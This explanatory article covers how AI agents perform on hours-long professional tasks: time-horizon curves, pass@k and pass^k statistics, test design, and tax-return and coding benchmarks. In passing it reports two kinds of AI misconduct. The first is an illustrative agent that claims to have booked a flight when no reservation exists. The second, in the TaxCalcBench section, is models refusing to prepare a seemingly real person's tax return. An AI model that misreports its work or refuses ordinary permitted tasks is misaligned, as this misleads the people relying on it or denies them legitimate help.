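# AI agents on professional tasks that take hours: success, variation between attempts, cost and oversight

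## What it means for an agent to complete a task of several hours

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) that works in a loop. It calls tools, such as a file reader or a web browser, reads their output, and repeats this until it submits a result. People now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person hours, such as preparing a tax return or building a software feature. An agent can finish such a job and still get it wrong, and it may succeed on one attempt and fail on another at the same job. Anyone who delegates this work therefore needs to know how often the results are right, whether someone can tell right results from wrong ones, and how much the attempts and the checking cost.

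### How an agent works through a long task

The model only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, instructions and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user or outputs a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any such command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

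That message ends the work, but it is weak evidence that the job is done, because the loop stops whenever the model stops calling tools. The product is usually something other than the message. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the user's machine. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end by saying it has booked the flight, when success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

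Long tasks strain the loop because the record keeps growing. Codex sends the model the whole history with every query, but every model has a context window, which limits how many tokens (fragments of text) it can handle in one query. When the record grows past a set length, the Codex harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. Anthropic describes an alternative, the context reset, in an article on harnesses for long-running software work. The harness starts a fresh agent with an empty window and gives it a file that sets out the state of the work and the next steps. Both methods can lose information. If the agent learns in the first hour of a tax job that one spouse changed employers in June, every summary and handoff has to preserve that fact until the agent adds up the wages.

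The harness determines what the model sees and can do, so the same model in a different harness is, for practical purposes, a different agent. A success rate therefore measures the model and harness together, a point Anthropic makes about its own agent evaluations.

### Attempts and task length

An attempt is one complete try at a task, from a fixed starting state to a submitted result. Papers also call it a run, a trial, an episode or a rollout. The trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including every message, tool call and tool output. Independent attempts at a task start with the same files and instructions, and none has access to the others' work. Corrections before submission don't start a new attempt, so an agent that fails a test and repairs its code six times has still made one attempt. A job that goes through three context resets is also one attempt, because the unfinished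 work carries over. Two attempts can end differently even from an identical start, because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, not how long the agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by the AI evaluation organisation METR, has the most developed version of this measure. It gives the task lengths at which METR predicts agents will succeed at a stated rate. For most of its tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow worker than an ordinary average. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from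 its own quality checks of the tasks.

METR notes that an agent's clock time varies greatly with the company whose servers run the model and with the exact setup. The time a person needs for a task stays fixed while agents change, so it can be used to compare this year's agent with last year's on the same task. It is also easier for someone delegating the task to relate to, since the alternative to the agent is usually a person who would spend those hours.

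The measure assumes a person who is new to the project, as an agent usually is. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and thinks its figures probably overestimate the time needed by a professional who already knows the project. For example, an accountant who has prepared the same family's return for ten years might need forty minutes, while an accountant new to the family would need three hours.

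Separate short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be divided among a thousand people. A long task can't be trivially split this way. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By the same logic, twenty simple tax returns for twenty clients are twenty short tasks, while one return with a small business, a house sale and statements from three brokers may be a long one.

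### A tax return with one wrong figure

Form 1040, the US individual income tax return, is a good running example because its parts depend heavily on one another. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), a language-model test from the tax software company Column Tax, divides the work into three stages. Document collection means gathering papers such as the W-2, on which an employer reports a worker's wages for the year. Preparation means entering the figures into tax software, and calculation means turning those entries into the completed return. TaxCalcBench covers only calculation and assumes the earlier stages were done perfectly, whereas an agent doing the whole job must complete all three.

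Suppose a married couple with two young children files jointly for 2025. One W-2 shows wages of $38,000 and the other $21,000. The couple has no other income, takes the standard deduction and qualifies for the usual credits. The agent finds both documents, but one is a poor scan, and while preparing the return the agent enters $26,000 instead of $21,000. The amounts below follow from the deduction and the child tax credit in *Instructions for Form 1040 (2025)* (2026) and from the *Tax and Earned Income Credit Tables* (2025), both published by the IRS, the federal tax authority.

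| Item on the return | Correct W-2 entry | Wrong W-2 entry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total wages | $59,000 | $64,000 |
| Adjusted gross income | $59,000 | $64,000 |
| Standard deduction | $31,500 | $31,500 |
| Taxable income | $27,500 | $32,500 |
| Tax before credits | $2,826 | $3,426 |
| Child tax credit, including the refundable part | $4,400 | $4,400 |
| Earned income credit | $1,138 | $85 |
| Due to the family, apart from tax withheld | $2,712 | $1,059 |

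The wrong wages carry over into adjusted gross income (total income less certain adjustments), which many later rules use. Taxable income rises by the same $5,000, and the tax by $600. The child tax credit is $2,200 per child in both versions. It cancels the tax, and the family receives the unused part as a payment. The earned income credit, which supports working families and shrinks as their income rises, almost disappears. The family loses $1,653 in total, nearly three times the extra tax alone. For a couple without children, the same error would only add $600 to the tax due.

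The wrong return looks normal. The agent has read the right rows of the tables, every line after the wages follows correctly from the lines above it, and the family is due a refund, as it expected. Someone can find the error in a minute by comparing the return with the two W-2s, but not by re-adding the columns. Other errors can have wider effects than one in the wages. According to Bock and colleagues, a single entry such as filing status (single, married filing jointly and so on) feeds into thousands of further calculations on Form 1040 alone.

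### A software change with tests

The other running example is a login system that lets a user in when the password field is empty. The bug comes from an illustrative task in Anthropic's guide. Suppose also that the website, the mobile app and the password-reset page all share the faulty code, so that a developer would need an afternoon to repair it. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the project's tests and submits its change.

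Those tests are small programs that exercise the code and report a pass or a fail. One tries to log in with an empty password and another with no password value at all, and each passes only if the system refuses. Both fail before the repair. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks from public Python projects, counts a change as correct only if the failing tests now pass and those that already passed still do. Automated tests can therefore reject many bad repairs before a person looks at them. The agent can also run any tests it has access to during the attempt and work on the failures.

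The tax return has no equivalent check for the mistake that matters here. A conventional tax engine, meaning fixed code that computes a return from its inputs, could do the calculation or check it. But if it were given $26,000 instead of the correct $21,000, it would compute the wrong return without detecting the error. There is no official answer to compare with either, since Bock and colleagues point out that the IRS doesn't maintain its own tax engine and that neither it nor the states supply an answer key. For TaxCalcBench, tax experts at Column Tax invented the taxpayers, and the company's engine verified the expected returns. Nobody does that for a real client, because if the correct return already existed, there would be no reason to have an agent prepare it.

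A project with decent tests starts with a check that the tax client would have to build from scratch, but tests can miss errors that nobody thought to test for. A repair that blocks empty passwords and also locks out everyone on the mobile app will pass both password tests, and if the project has no test for the app, the team may first hear about the problem from its customers. Tests can also reject good work. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location.

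### Graders, selectors and three success rates

In a test of agents, the grader is whatever decides whether a result is correct, such as an answer key, a set of hidden tests or a panel of expert judges. The grader in TaxCalcBench compares the most important lines of the main form with the expected amounts, and under its strict standard one wrong line makes the whole return wrong. Graders like these require someone to prepare the answer, or at least a way to judge it, beforehand.

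Somebody who orders five attempts at a real tax return has to choose one of them. The selector is whatever makes that choice using only information that would be available on a real job, which rules out an answer key. It could be a rule such as "take the refund that most attempts agree on", a second model that compares each return with the W-2s, or an accountant. Each can fail in its own way. The majority rule, for example, picks the wrong refund if the bad scan misleads three of the five attempts. For the login repair, the project's visible tests can serve as a selector. Hidden tests with much the same code are a grader, because only an examiner can run them.

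Checks without an answer key can also happen within a single attempt. In one of Anthropic's harnesses, a separate evaluator agent clicks through the application as a user would, grades it against criteria agreed beforehand with the coding agent, and sends the faults back for repair. Like a selector choosing among several attempts, this evaluator has to judge the work without knowing the right answer.

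Three measures summarise the results of repeated attempts, and all of them rely on a grader. The simplest, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. It estimates how likely the result is to be right when a person hands over the job once and uses whatever comes back.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Someone delegating a task can use it to judge whether paying for k attempts is likely to produce a correct result. Whether they end up with that result depends on how they choose among the attempts. A software team with good tests may get most of the benefit, but a taxpayer who has five returns and can't tell which one is correct gains much less.

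Pass^k (read "pass to the k") requires all k attempts to succeed. This is the relevant measure for someone who wants to give an agent the same kind of job every week and stop checking each result. Bock and colleagues trace pass@k to HumanEval, a 2021 coding benchmark, and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents that deal with users and tools. The three measures are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the agent always succeeds or always fails.

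pass^k does describe repetitions of one task, though. An accountant with fifty clients has fifty different returns, some much harder than others, and the chance that an agent gets all fifty right is a different quantity from the chance that it gets one of them right fifty times in a row.

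## Mathematical models of long tasks and repeated attempts

Those fifty returns also differ in length, and agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Several researchers have fitted curves to this decline, nearly all using METR's data. In that data, many agents attempted software and research tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than twenty hours. Given an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, such a curve predicts its success rate at any other length. The curve describes how results differ across a set of tasks, and a good fit doesn't explain why an agent failed. Other formulas cover repeated attempts at a single task. They follow exactly from their assumptions, so their accuracy depends on whether real attempts meet those assumptions.

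### How success falls with task length

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The central idea is the hazard, which is the chance that the agent fails in the next minute of the task (in human time), given that it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard stays constant, the chance of success on a task of length t is

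S(t) = 2^(-t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life.

The rationale for the model is that a long task has many steps, and failure at any of them can end the attempt. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right will get through 10 steps about 90% of the time, but through 69 steps only about half the time. The steps needn't be equally long or hard. The model only requires that the chance of success depends on the total time a human would need, however that time is divided into steps. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

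Time horizons also shrink sharply as the required success rate rises. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that close enough to a third, given the noise in the data.

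The model shouldn't work for tasks that get longer without needing more steps. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives questions about videos as an example. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of half an hour to an hour, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR suspects that answering a question takes about as many steps for a long video as for a short one.

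In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's:

S(t) = 2^(-(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the constant-hazard curve. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. Ord then conceded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably declines. He was convinced by the same result appearing for every model, not by the better fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. By his account, the values for AI agents cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved, while the human value is about 0.37. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would then do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

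METR itself uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. METR (2026), in a research note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula that can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log2(t/h)))

where b is the slope per doubling of task length. On METR's original tasks b averaged roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by about 1.8.

The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, about the length of the login repair. The values of κ and b are illustrative.

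| Curve | Success at 1 hour | At 8 hours | At 16 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 25% | 6% | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 74% | 35% | 20% | 36 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Logistic, b = 0.6 | 77% | 35% | 23% | 48 minutes | 71 seconds |

Between one hour and sixteen, the Weibull and logistic curves never differ by more than about three percentage points, which is too little for METR's data to show which is right. METR tested a range of curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic predicted about equally well. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent, which suggests that the slopes fitted to single agents are partly noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by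 then, the choice among reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

The estimates differ much more at 99%. According to Ord, the fitted Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic value. (In the table it is about a sixth, because the parameters there don't come from a fit.) He finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible in advance, but says the data can't settle which curve is right. Failures are rare in this range, so even a fairly large test may contain almost none. A hundred attempts will all succeed 37% of the time if the true success rate is 99%, and 13% of the time if it is 98%.

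Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and even a few such failures have a large effect on the whole curve, because a logistic curve can only fit them by becoming flatter everywhere. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the record, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The curves are least trustworthy at high success rates, which is the range that matters to anyone who wants to stop checking an agent's work. Repeated tests on the kind of task in question would be better evidence than extrapolation from a 50% horizon.

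With all three curves, difficulty also rises steadily with the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line to the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. Tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The straight line looks reasonable for work that takes hours, but none of METR's tasks takes more than about 30 hours, so nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones.

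### Falling hazard or a mix of easy and hard tasks

The curves compare short tasks with longer ones, and each attempt contributes only a pass or a fail, with no record of when things went wrong. A κ below 1 therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. If the risk did decline in this way, a supervisor could put more trust in an attempt that had gone well for three hours than in one that had just begun.

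Ord had already noticed the difficulty in 2025. Human success in METR's data was about 50% at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would have given a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the graph might combine people of different ability. In a footnote, he applied the same reasoning to tasks, which may also differ in difficulty per hour.

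This effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and 1.5 hours on the other half, and that the hazard is constant within every task. Its average success rate will be 79% at one hour, 50% at four hours and 37% at eight. These figures are close to the Weibull and logistic rows of the table, although the hazard does not fall during any attempt. At eight hours the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, and about 97% of its successes come from the easy ones. Demographers see the same effect in death rates. Frail people die first, so the average risk among survivors grows more slowly than the risk to any one person.

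Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves this more generally. Any logistic curve of METR's kind can come from a mix of constant hazards if its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. The logistic curve in the table meets this condition, since its horizons are 48 minutes and four hours. Every Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less can also come from such a mix. Even if the hazard rises during each task, the curve for a mix of tasks may not show it. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, because they all produce exactly the same curve.

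Real task sets are mixed, both because tasks differ in difficulty and because their recorded lengths are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task listed at four hours might therefore take a typical professional twelve hours.

Experiments that score an agent's work step by step can measure the hazard directly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which models were given the necessary knowledge and a plan, and only had to carry it out. Earlier errors made later errors more likely in models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 remained relatively stable up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned first. These results are evidence against a general rule that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes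 on, but the experiments left out the planning and fact-finding that take up much of a real tax return or software repair.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then pass@k is 1 - (1 - p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A tester doesn't know p, however. The tester makes n attempts, counts c successes and has to estimate both measures from those two numbers. The standard estimators are

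pass@k = 1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. The estimators date from the papers that introduced the two measures.

Both formulas use every possible group of k attempts from the n that took place. Suppose an agent tries the login repair ten times and succeeds six times. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts. Four of those groups contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. Twenty groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%.

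Putting the observed success rate straight into p^k gives 0.6^3 here, or 22%, which is too high. This calculation in effect draws three attempts with replacement, so it can count the same successful attempt two or three times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that it overestimates pass^k on average whenever k is above 1 and success is neither certain nor impossible.

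The error is largest when k is close to n. If an agent passes a task 19 times out of 20, the shortcut puts pass^20 at 0.95^20, or 0.36. The proper estimator gives 0, because the only group of twenty attempts includes the failure. The agent could still pass all twenty attempts in another test. If its true success rate is 95%, it will do so 36% of the time, and the estimator will then give 1. Over many such tests, the proper estimates therefore average 0.36, the correct value, whereas the shortcut would average 0.52. When n equals k, though, the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1, so it is unreliable for any single task. An agent that passes all twenty attempts could easily have a true success rate of 95%.

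The estimators need n separate attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases in a single submission as n. A login repair that passes nine of the project's ten tests is one failed attempt, and it does not show what the agent would do on a second try.

### Why pass@1 does not determine the other measures

An agent's average success rate determines its pass@k and pass^k on a single task, but not their averages over many tasks, which also depend on how unevenly the successes are distributed across the tasks. The three agents below all have a pass@1 of 60%.

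| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Chance of success after one failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Even: 60% on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% | 60% |
| Mixed: 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the rest | 60% | 92% | 30% | 38% |
| All-or-nothing: always solves 60% of tasks, never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The even agent can solve almost any task in five attempts, but it rarely succeeds five times in a row, so someone has to check every result. The all-or-nothing agent gains nothing from extra attempts, but someone who knows which tasks it can do could give it only those tasks and stop checking, as long as the tasks and the agent stay the same. Both agents have a pass@1 of 60%, which only limits pass^5 to between 8% and 60%, and pass@5 to between 60% and 99%.

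Tran-Truong and Le prove the lower limit for pass^k in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026). Average pass^k is at least the kth power of the average success rate when a shared factor varies between tasks or groups of attempts and affects all the attempts in a group. That factor might be the task's difficulty, the prompt's wording or the state of the software. On the tax return, it might be the bad scan, which could lead every attempt to the same wrong wages.

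METR's records resemble the mixed or all-or-nothing agent much more than the even one. METR typically has an agent attempt each task eight times, and an agent with a 50% chance on a task would get eight identical results less than 1% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, an agent's attempts at a task would all end the same way about 60% of the time. In the data, they did so 83% of the time. Much of the difference is presumably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Their best model also had to include a correlation between an agent's attempts at the same task, because particular agents do unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks.

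The mixed agent has a 60% chance of success on its first attempt at a task, but only a 38% chance on the second if the first fails. Someone who delegates work and assumes that every attempt has an independent 60% chance will therefore expect too much from a fifth attempt.

Pairs of attempts can also help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two attempts at a four-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an eight-hour task that is equally hard per hour. The chance that both four-hour attempts succeed (pass^2) should then equal the success rate at eight hours, even if some tasks are harder than others. In the earlier mix of tasks with half-lives of 16 and 1.5 hours, both figures are 37%. If the hazard fell during each task, two fresh starts would be riskier than one long attempt, so pass^2 at four hours would be lower than the success rate at eight; it would be higher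 if the hazard rose.

Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. In METR's older release, results for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising hazard, even when he compared only attempts launched at different times, which are less likely to share a temporary fault. In the newer release, results for nine of the ten strongest models pointed to a rising hazard across all tasks, but none clearly did when he kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

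The comparison assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. Zhao says the data can't verify either assumption. If difficulty for agents rises faster than the time people need, pass^2 would look the same even if the hazard stayed constant during an attempt. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore weak. The case for trusting an attempt more because it has been running for three hours is also weak.

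### How many tasks and attempts a test needs

Uneven difficulty also affects how precisely a test can measure an agent. Milletarì and Kundu, both at Microsoft, model a test as random sampling in two stages. First, M tasks are drawn from a larger population. Each task has its own success rate for the agent, and these rates follow a distribution with mean μ and variance τ². Then the agent makes N attempts at each task, and each attempt succeeds with that task's probability. The distribution can have any shape, so the model covers the even agent (τ² = 0), the all-or-nothing agent and everything in between.

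The average over all attempts estimates μ. The square of its standard error, which is the typical size of its error, is

τ²/M + v/(M × N)

where v is the average of p(1 - p) over the tasks. The first term reflects luck in which tasks ended up in the test, and the second reflects luck in the attempts themselves. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, drawing the tasks' success rates evenly from 0 to 100%. The average success rate was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave only 2.5. The 95% ranges are roughly 34% to 63% with the correct error and 43% to 53% with the smaller one. A tester who made this mistake could easily report that one agent was better than another when the difference came from the choice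 of tasks.

The formula also shows how precise an estimate a tester can get from a given number of attempts. The table again assumes that success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and it gives the theoretical standard error rather than the estimate from one simulation.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error of pass@1 | Largest k for pass@k and pass^k |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
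| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.8 points | 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 points | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points | 4 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points | 1 |

Making five times as many attempts at the same twenty tasks barely improves the estimate, while spreading the original 400 attempts over 400 tasks cuts the error by more than half. But a test with one attempt per task can't distinguish the even agent from the all-or-nothing agent, so it can't narrow the wide limits above on pass^k.

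To estimate pass^5, the tester needs at least five attempts per task, but it is still better to use many tasks. Under the same assumption, with 400 attempts in total, the standard error for pass^5 is 4.2 points for 80 tasks with five attempts each and 4.8 points for 40 tasks with ten attempts each. Costs may favour more attempts per task, since a new task needs a grader and perhaps several paid professionals to time it, while another attempt at an old task needs only the agent. Milletarì and Kundu leave to future work how best to divide a budget between tasks and attempts.

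They also tried the framework on two versions of Qwen-3.8-27B, one before and one after further training, in five business settings with about a hundred tasks each. Training raised pass@1 in every setting, by between 4 and 15 points. Across all the tasks, they found no statistically clear difference in pass@5 or pass@20, but their estimates of pass^k rose. The simplest reading is that the training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Such an improvement would help someone who takes the first result much more than someone who can make twenty attempts and has a good selector.

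The first term of the formula matters only when generalising beyond the tasks tested. Enough repeated attempts can measure an agent's success on these twenty tasks to any desired precision. An accountant who wants to predict its success on next year's clients' returns needs more tasks, and they have to resemble those returns, because more attempts cannot correct for an unrepresentative set. Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. METR's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families, so METR resamples whole families when it calculates its uncertainty. The resulting ranges for a 50% time horizon often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

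A firm that wants to hand over one recurring job needs to know how reliably an agent does that job, rather than how it performs on average across different jobs. The firm should therefore make many attempts at a few typical examples, even though this would be a poor way to rank agents in general. Twenty successes out of twenty would be encouraging, but as the 95% example shows, they wouldn't justify ending checks if one bad result in twenty is too many.

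## Tests on tax returns and accounts

Tax work is easier to score than most professional work, because experts can settle the correct amount for every line in advance. Testers differ widely in what they supply to the agent. Some provide every fact in a labelled field, others a stack of documents, and in one test the agent has to ask for facts that were held back. What they supply can matter more than which model they test. On one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of returns right without tools and 100% when it first wrote and debugged a program to do the calculations.

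### Calculating a return from complete inputs

TaxCalcBench, the Column Tax test, originally had 51 invented federal returns for tax year 2024. They are fairly simple, with wages, self-employment or investment income and the common family credits. The model receives each fact in a labelled field, such as 50,000 for "Box 1" of a W-2, so it can't misread a scan or overlook a document. It has no tools. The prompt lists the lines of Form 1040 with short instructions, and the model writes an amount for each. Bock and colleagues also told the models they were helping test tax software, because some had refused to prepare what looked like a real person's return.

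The test has a strict standard, which fails a return if any line is wrong, and a lenient one, which allows each line to be off by up to $5. In July 2025 the best of four models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns right on the strict standard and 52% on the lenient one. It got 81% of individual lines right. Some models did better when allowed more reasoning before answering. Claude Opus 4 rose from 8% to 27%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed between 28% and 32% at every setting.

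Much of the gap between the two standards comes from one line of the return, the tax on taxable income. For taxable income under $100,000, the IRS requires taxpayers to look up their tax in a table that moves in steps of $50. The models often applied the bracket percentages instead. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789, while the table gives $2,792. A $3 difference would hardly matter to a family, so the lenient score is probably closer to what a client would count as correct. Even by the lenient standard, the best model got almost half the returns wrong.

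Column Tax, which sells a conventional tax engine, concludes in its paper that such engines are still necessary. In *Law And Order* (2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere tested newer models on TaxCalcBench, using returns for tax year 2025. Without tools and on the strict standard, GPT-6 got 38% of returns right, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 40%, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got 6%.

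The two sets of scores aren't comparable, so the small difference between them doesn't necessarily mean there was little progress in more than a year. The 2025 returns follow newer rules, and Han and colleagues say their set includes state returns, which the first edition left out. When they allowed web search, GPT-6's score rose to 66%, Opus 5.5's to 64% and Fable 5.1's to 48%. Some of the errors made without it were therefore probably due to missing information, such as the current tables, rather than an inability to apply it.

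### Adding a tax engine

An obvious objection to these tests is that nobody needs a language model to do the sums. Accrual, which sells AI tax preparation to accounting firms, makes this argument in Accounting Today's *"AI can't do accounting" benchmarks are asking the wrong question*. In a system like Accrual's, the model reads the documents and fills in typed worksheet fields, and a conventional engine validates the entries and computes the return. A buyer of such a system therefore learns very little from an unaided model's trouble with the tax tables.

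Accrual also objects to all-or-nothing grading. An agent that stops to ask whether a client's 19-year-old still counts as a dependent hasn't produced the right number, but the accountant reviewing the draft would much rather have the question than an unflagged guess.

Han and colleagues' main experiment is a good test of the part about calculation, because the models wrote the engine themselves. For each cell on each form, a model wrote a small function from the official instructions. The researchers ran the program on example returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and compared every cell with the expected value. The model then rewrote the functions whose results didn't match. The researchers made no further changes to the program and ran it on the TaxCalcBench returns, which had not been used to write or repair it. They compared this method with writing the program in one pass and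 with ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the program without being told which cell was the first to go wrong.

| Model | No tools | Web search | Program, one pass | Program, ordinary debugging | Program, cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
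| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |

The figures are strict scores for tax year 2025. The paper reports a test set of 51 returns, but the percentages fit 50 returns in the first two columns and 40 in the other three, so the columns may not cover the same returns. This can't explain GPT-6's improvement, because its program would still have scored 78% even if it had failed all 11 missing returns.

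Accrual is right about calculation, because Kimi K3 could hardly complete a return by itself but wrote a program that completed nearly all of them. The choice of repair method seems to matter less, since ordinary debugging worked better than the paper's own method for three of these four models.

A program also repeats its errors, because it always gives the same output for the same inputs, unlike a model that works out each return afresh. For tax year 2024, GPT-5.5's program after cell-by-cell repair got 91% of cells right but only 35% of returns, mainly because it got the refund line wrong, which made every return with a refund incorrect. An accountant with fifty clients would see the same fault on return after return. Such a fault is easier to find and fix than a random slip, but it does more damage until someone notices.

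A perfect test score doesn't prove that such a program is correct, either. The TaxCalcBench returns exercised about 73% of the code's branches, the alternative paths it follows for different circumstances. Han and colleagues also sampled 50 cells from a program by Opus 5.5 and used another agent to compare them with a reference version. The agent proved 43 of them equivalent. In six of the other seven, Opus 5.5's code was wrong for at least some taxpayers. In the seventh, the reference was wrong because it used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 given in the instructions.

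An engine can't correct wrong inputs, as the $26,000 W-2 entry showed. TaxCalcBench supplies perfect inputs, but Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, measured how often a model gets them wrong when it has to take them from ordinary sentences. They used 100 invented cases under nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. To count as correct, an answer had to match to the nearest dollar.

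When GPT-5 worked out the tax directly, it got 76 of 100 cases right and 24 wrong. The researchers then gave it correct rules that people had written in Prolog, a logic programming language, along with five similar worked cases. The model only had to translate the facts of the new case into Prolog, and a solver calculated the tax. With this method, GPT-5 got 86 cases right and 9 wrong, and the system gave no answer in the other 5. GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, improved from 48 right to 87, with 8 wrong.

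With the engine, the two models performed almost equally well. Nearly one answer in ten was still wrong even though the rules and arithmetic were exact, most likely because the model had recorded the facts incorrectly. Newer models presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but the cases were only a few sentences long, and a real client's papers are much messier.

### Starting from documents

In early 2026 *The New York Times* tested four chatbots (Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) on eight fictional tax situations from training materials by TaxSlayer, a tax-filing service. The chatbots miscalculated the refund or the amount owed by more than $2,000 on average, according to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's syndicated copy of the Times article. They made mistakes even when they had all the necessary forms. The most advanced models did better when the reporters sorted every piece of information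 by the IRS document it belonged to and uploaded those documents.

The test covered only eight situations, so a few very large errors could account for much of the average. The effect of sorting the papers is more informative. Whoever sorts them does most of the preparation stage for the chatbot, and people who need help with their taxes often don't know which documents matter.

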